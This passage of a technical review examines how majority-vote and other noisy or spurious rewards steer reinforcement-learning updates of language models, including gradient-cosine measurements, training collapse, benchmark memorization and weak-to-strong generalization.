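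|v₁ + … + v_B|² = B L² (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

If the vectors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the length of their sum grows with the square root of the batch size B. If they share a direction, the length eventually grows in proportion to B. Doubling a large batch therefore nearly doubles the shared signal but makes a sum of unrelated errors only about 41% longer.

Now suppose a share w of the questions have wrong majority labels. Let L_e be the typical length of the resulting errors (counting only the part at right angles to G_true) and ρ_e their average pairwise cosine. Applying the formula to the errors and to the true gradients gives

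R² = w × (L_e² / L²) × (1 + (wB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

The table shows the results for 30% wrong labels, errors the same length as the true gradients, and ρ = 0.02. This value of ρ is close to the 0.022 that Wilson and colleagues measured in Qwen3-4B-Base on questions where the majority answer was right.

| Questions in the batch | R if errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0) | R if errors share a direction (ρ_e = 0.02) |
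|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Unrelated errors fade towards zero. Related errors leave a floor of w(L_e/L)√(ρ_e/ρ), here 0.30, however large the batch.

Random flips are the simplest case of unrelated errors. If each answer's reward r is flipped with probability e, its expected value is (1 − 2e)r + e by the label-noise formula. GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes the constant e, so the expected update is (1 − 2e)G_true, where G_true is the expected update with correct rewards. Flipping 20% of the rewards therefore shrinks the expected update to 60% of its original size but doesn't change its direction.

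Majority-vote errors were nearly as unrelated as random ones. Their average pairwise cosine in Qwen3-4B-Base was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, about the same as for a reward of pure noise.

### A cosine corrected for noise

A direct comparison of the two updates would understate their agreement. Much of every gradient is specific to its question, so even two true-label updates computed from different questions had cosines of only 0.37 to 0.84, depending on the model. Wilson and colleagues corrected for this by splitting the questions into two halves and computing three cosines:

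- X, between the majority-vote update on one half and the true-label update on the other
- Y, between the true-label updates on the two halves
- Z, between the majority-vote updates on the two halves

The corrected cosine, X / √(YZ), estimates what the cosine would be with an unlimited number of questions. Charles Spearman published this formula in 1904 for correlations between noisy measurements. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, X was 0.834, Y was 0.842 and Z was 0.831, so the corrected cosine was 0.997.

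The corrected cosine for majority voting was between 0.997 and 1.013 on all five models tested, three Qwen and two Llama. Values above 1 are sampling error. Wilson and colleagues then scored the same answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base with other rewards.

| Reward | Answers with a wrong reward | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True labels, 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
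| True labels, 20% flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True labels, 30% flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Off-the-shelf reward model | not applicable | 0.982 |
| Confidence reward, adjusted for length | not applicable | 0.969 |

The length rule flips the labels of the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, so it wrongly penalizes and rewards the same kinds of answers on every question. With 30% of labels flipped, these errors outweighed the true signal, and the update pointed slightly away from the true direction.

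The last two rewards differ from the true labels by 11 and 14 degrees. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to tendencies that recur across questions, such as a reward model scoring confident answers higher. The confidence reward, self-certainty, had a corrected cosine between 0.94 and 0.97 on the Qwen models but only 0.76 and 0.79 on the two Llama models. The study trained no model on either reward, so these angles do not show how much damage such rewards would do.

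The measurements are also less precise than they appear from the averages. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the 95% interval runs from 0.92 to 1.07, wide enough to include a deviation as large as the reward model's. Only the interval for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 0.989 to 1.006, is narrow enough to exclude a cosine of 0.98.

### Errors the cosine can miss

The cosine describes the whole update, so it can hide a problem with one subject, just as an overall AUROC can. Suppose 6% of the questions in a batch tend to be answered with myths, the majority label is wrong for all of them, and the errors are as long as the true gradients but ten times as aligned with each other. The floor is then 0.06 × √10, or 0.19, and the cosine is 0.98. The update would look almost perfect even though part of it taught the model to favor myths.

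Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail on widely held misconceptions, where the same errors recur across questions. They tested only mathematics, in which a wrong answer to one problem usually has little to do with a wrong answer to the next.

Their main comparison also leaves out every question whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, because true labels give such a question no gradient. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this removed 92 of 256 questions. When they put those questions back, the corrected cosine was 0.985, with an interval that included 1, but misdirection in the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. Self-consistent errors add nothing to either update, so the cosine does not measure them.

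### Twenty steps of training

To test whether the errors stay unrelated as a model changes, Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of mathematics problems, once with majority labels and once with true ones. Each step used 256 problems and 16 answers per problem. At step 20, the majority-label update delivered 98% of the true-label update and pointed 14 degrees away from it. The errors were still about as unrelated as random ones.

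The two runs ended with different accuracies on MATH-500, as the table shows. The original model's majority answer was right on 74.7% of those problems.

| Training labels | Gain for a single answer | Majority accuracy, 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority votes | 23.7 points | 77.2% |
| True answers | 26.2 points | 84.5% |

Majority voting produced about nine tenths of the gain in single-answer accuracy but only about a quarter of the gain in majority accuracy. It mostly taught the model to give its majority answer the first time, as the sharpening rule predicts.

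Still, some wrong majority answers did become right. Of 134 problems at the hardest level, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training, and 13 of those (20%) had a right one by step 20, compared with 7% from resampling alone. Three of the other 68 went from right to wrong. Almost none of these problems were in the training set, so the corrections must have come from training on other problems.

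The remaining gap is hard to attribute to misdirection within a single step. Doubling the batch to 512 problems did not close it. Wilson and colleagues suggest that small errors add up over time. Across nine successive steps, they found an average cosine of 0.030 between errors at different steps, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for true gradients. The accumulated error grew as the number of steps to the power 0.594, slightly faster than the power of 0.540 they obtained after randomizing the errors' signs.

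True gradients accumulated even faster, with an exponent of 0.762. If both exponents held over a longer run, the accumulated error would shrink relative to the accumulated signal. The measured build-up therefore doesn't predict a collapse by itself, and something else would have to change later in training to cause one.

### Why longer runs collapse

These results seem to contradict the collapses described earlier, which Li Wang and colleagues traced to wrong majority labels. The studies differ in several ways, some of which researchers have tested.

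The most obvious possibility is that Wilson and colleagues stopped training too early to see a collapse, since many of the runs that collapsed had first improved for hundreds of steps. Their majority-vote run already showed small signs of divergence by step 20. The gap between its majority-vote reward and true accuracy had grown from 9 to 15 percentage points, while the gap in the other run stayed at 9 to 10. The entropy of the majority-vote model's output also rose sharply after step 15, which the study does not analyze. In the collapse studied by He and colleagues, entropy fell.

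Wilson and colleagues suggest that repeating questions lets errors accumulate. Their run used 5,120 of 29,000 problems in its first 20 steps, so it did not need to repeat any. But experiments by He and colleagues with different training-set sizes do not support repetition as a sufficient cause of collapse. Training was stable on the smallest set, where the model saw each question 600 times, and collapsed on the largest, where it saw each question about once.

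Batch size may matter more. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the shared part of the true gradients becomes larger than the question-specific part once a batch has about 43 questions. He and colleagues trained the same model with 32 questions per step. By the formula above, unrelated errors would cause about twice as much misdirection in a batch of 32 as in one of 256.

He et al. also found that collapse came sooner when each update used fewer questions. With one question per update, three of seven models collapsed within 22 steps. This fits the cancellation argument, although using fewer questions per update also means more updates per step. Collapse also came sooner with more samples per question, which cancellation does not explain. Unrelated errors should average out over hundreds of steps, so they don't easily explain why a model learns to give one answer to everything.

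| Possible cause of collapse | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Li Wang and colleagues ignored questions with wrong labels | Training was stable |
| Repeated questions | He and colleagues varied the size of the training set | The most repeated sets were stable |
| Few questions per update | He and colleagues varied the number | Fewer questions brought collapse sooner |
| Choice of model | Several groups trained different models | The timing varied, but a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also collapsed |
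| Errors that come to share a direction | None during a collapse | Unknown |

The last explanation would reconcile the findings. Early in training, the wrong label may be 12 on one problem and 350 on the next, so the errors cancel. Once the model begins to answer "7" to many problems, many wrong labels are also "7". These labels all reward the same behavior, so the errors add up. Measuring how closely the errors align at every stage of a run that collapses would test this directly.

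The studies also disagree about whether to use labels from the original model. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabeled the trained model's answers with the original model's majority votes. These labels were nearly as accurate as those from the trained model's current votes but produced only 63% of the true-label update, so they recommend using current votes. Shafayat and colleagues had found that fixed labels made long runs much more stable. Both may be right, since smaller updates slow training somewhat but labels that change with the model can drift with it.

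### Gains from wrong and random rewards

Training on wrong labels can also raise accuracy without cancellation. He et al. trained a model on six problems, one at a time, using a confidence reward that mostly favored wrong answers. In each case, the model then correctly answered two other problems it had previously gotten wrong. Each update used only one problem, so no other questions could cancel the error.

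In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on rewards that carry little or no information about correctness. Before training, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4%.

| Answers that earn a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Those that match the true answer | 29.1 |
| Those that match the original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| Those that match a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
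| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those with a final answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Wrong labels might help because many are close to the truth, or because an answer must be complete and readable to match them. Neither reason applies to random rewards, which under GRPO should raise each answer's probability as often as they lower it.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of training can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 stops gaining at 0.024. A token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to hit its limit, which is impossible. Clipping therefore limits increases for rare tokens more than for common ones, and the model increasingly favours what it already tends to do. Without clipping, random rewards had no consistent effect, and performance rose or fell by chance from run to run.

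This model already tended to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run it. It did so in 65% of its answers, and those were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training on uninformative rewards raised the share with code to 90% or more. Simply making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by more than 21 points.

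Random and wrong-label rewards rarely helped models outside the Qwen family and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues also often saw no gain from TTRL on other families, although Zuo and colleagues had reported some gains for Llama. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvement in capability.

This weakens the accuracy evidence in Wilson and colleagues' study, because they trained only one model, a Qwen model, and did not train it on random rewards for comparison. Part of its 23.7-point gain might have appeared with any reward. This objection applies less to the gradient measurements, because they compare rewards on identical answers and include two Llama models.

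### Test questions the model has already seen

Memorization is another possible explanation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%.

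The same Qwen model completed 42% of AMC problems and 20% of AIME 2024 problems exactly, but none from AIME 2025 or from a set released in May 2025. Several of TTRL's large gains were on AMC, AIME 2024 and MATH-500. If a model has memorized the answers to a test, training without labels may only make it more likely to retrieve them.

Wu and colleagues tested this with arithmetic problems that a program had just generated, so no model could have seen them. Only correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B beyond its original limits. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly reduced accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in more than their novelty. For example, a habit such as writing code might help less with them. However, Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern on AIME 2025, where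 true labels had a clear advantage and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Some of the apparent gain also came from formatting. Qwen's base models scored much lower with the official chat format than without it. Wu and colleagues found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement from training only raised it to the score it could already get without that format.

Researchers still disagree about how much memorization explains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also examines clipping and random rewards, and argues that its training data do not overlap with the data listed for Qwen2.5-Math. Even so, the model could still have memorized test questions, which is the main concern of Wu and colleagues. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it treats questions that went from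 wrong to right during training as leaked, so it assumes part of what it tries to explain.

### Students that outdo their labels

Well before these experiments, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied training on flawed labels in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They fine-tuned a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. The larger model, or student, nearly always did better than the small one, even though some of its training labels were wrong. The labels were not self-derived in the usual sense, because they came from a weaker model, but training still had to teach the student the task without teaching it the errors.

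They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the larger model's performance after training on true labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. EleutherAI, a research group that later followed up the work, notes that a student that perfectly imitates its supervisor's flaws recovers none of the gap.

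With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the median recovery on language tasks was about 25%. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, recovery was usually about 10%. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, accuracy often rose at first and then fell within one pass through the data, as the student began to learn the supervisor's errors.

For language tasks, Burns and colleagues changed the training objective to reinforce the student's own confident predictions, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels. Adding this form of self-derived label raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%, because the student's confidence was a better guide than the weak labels. When the student was only slightly stronger than its supervisor, the change helped little or made the results worse.

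Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of error while holding the error rate constant. In one experiment, they trained linear probes, the students, on a model's internal representations of science questions. One set of labels came from a weaker probe that used only part of each representation, so a student could reproduce its errors exactly. The student trained on this set was barely more accurate than the labels. When they instead flipped the same number of true labels at random, the student was much more accurate than its training labels.

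They found a similar contrast when they fine-tuned whole models. When the wrong labels were all on the longest prompts, the student learned the errors quickly. With random errors, it often kept improving throughout training. This agrees with the length experiment by Wilson and colleagues, although that experiment measured the direction of single updates, not trained models.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's opinion to every prompt, which made the supervisor's errors trivial to copy. Average recovery fell to 0.2%, and reinforcing the student's confidence raised recovery only to 4.6%.

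In the ordinary experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not continue, because future models may be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. Training a model on labels derived from its own answers carries a related risk, since the model already makes the errors it would have to avoid learning. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, have since studied theoretically how much a strong model can gain over its weak supervisor.
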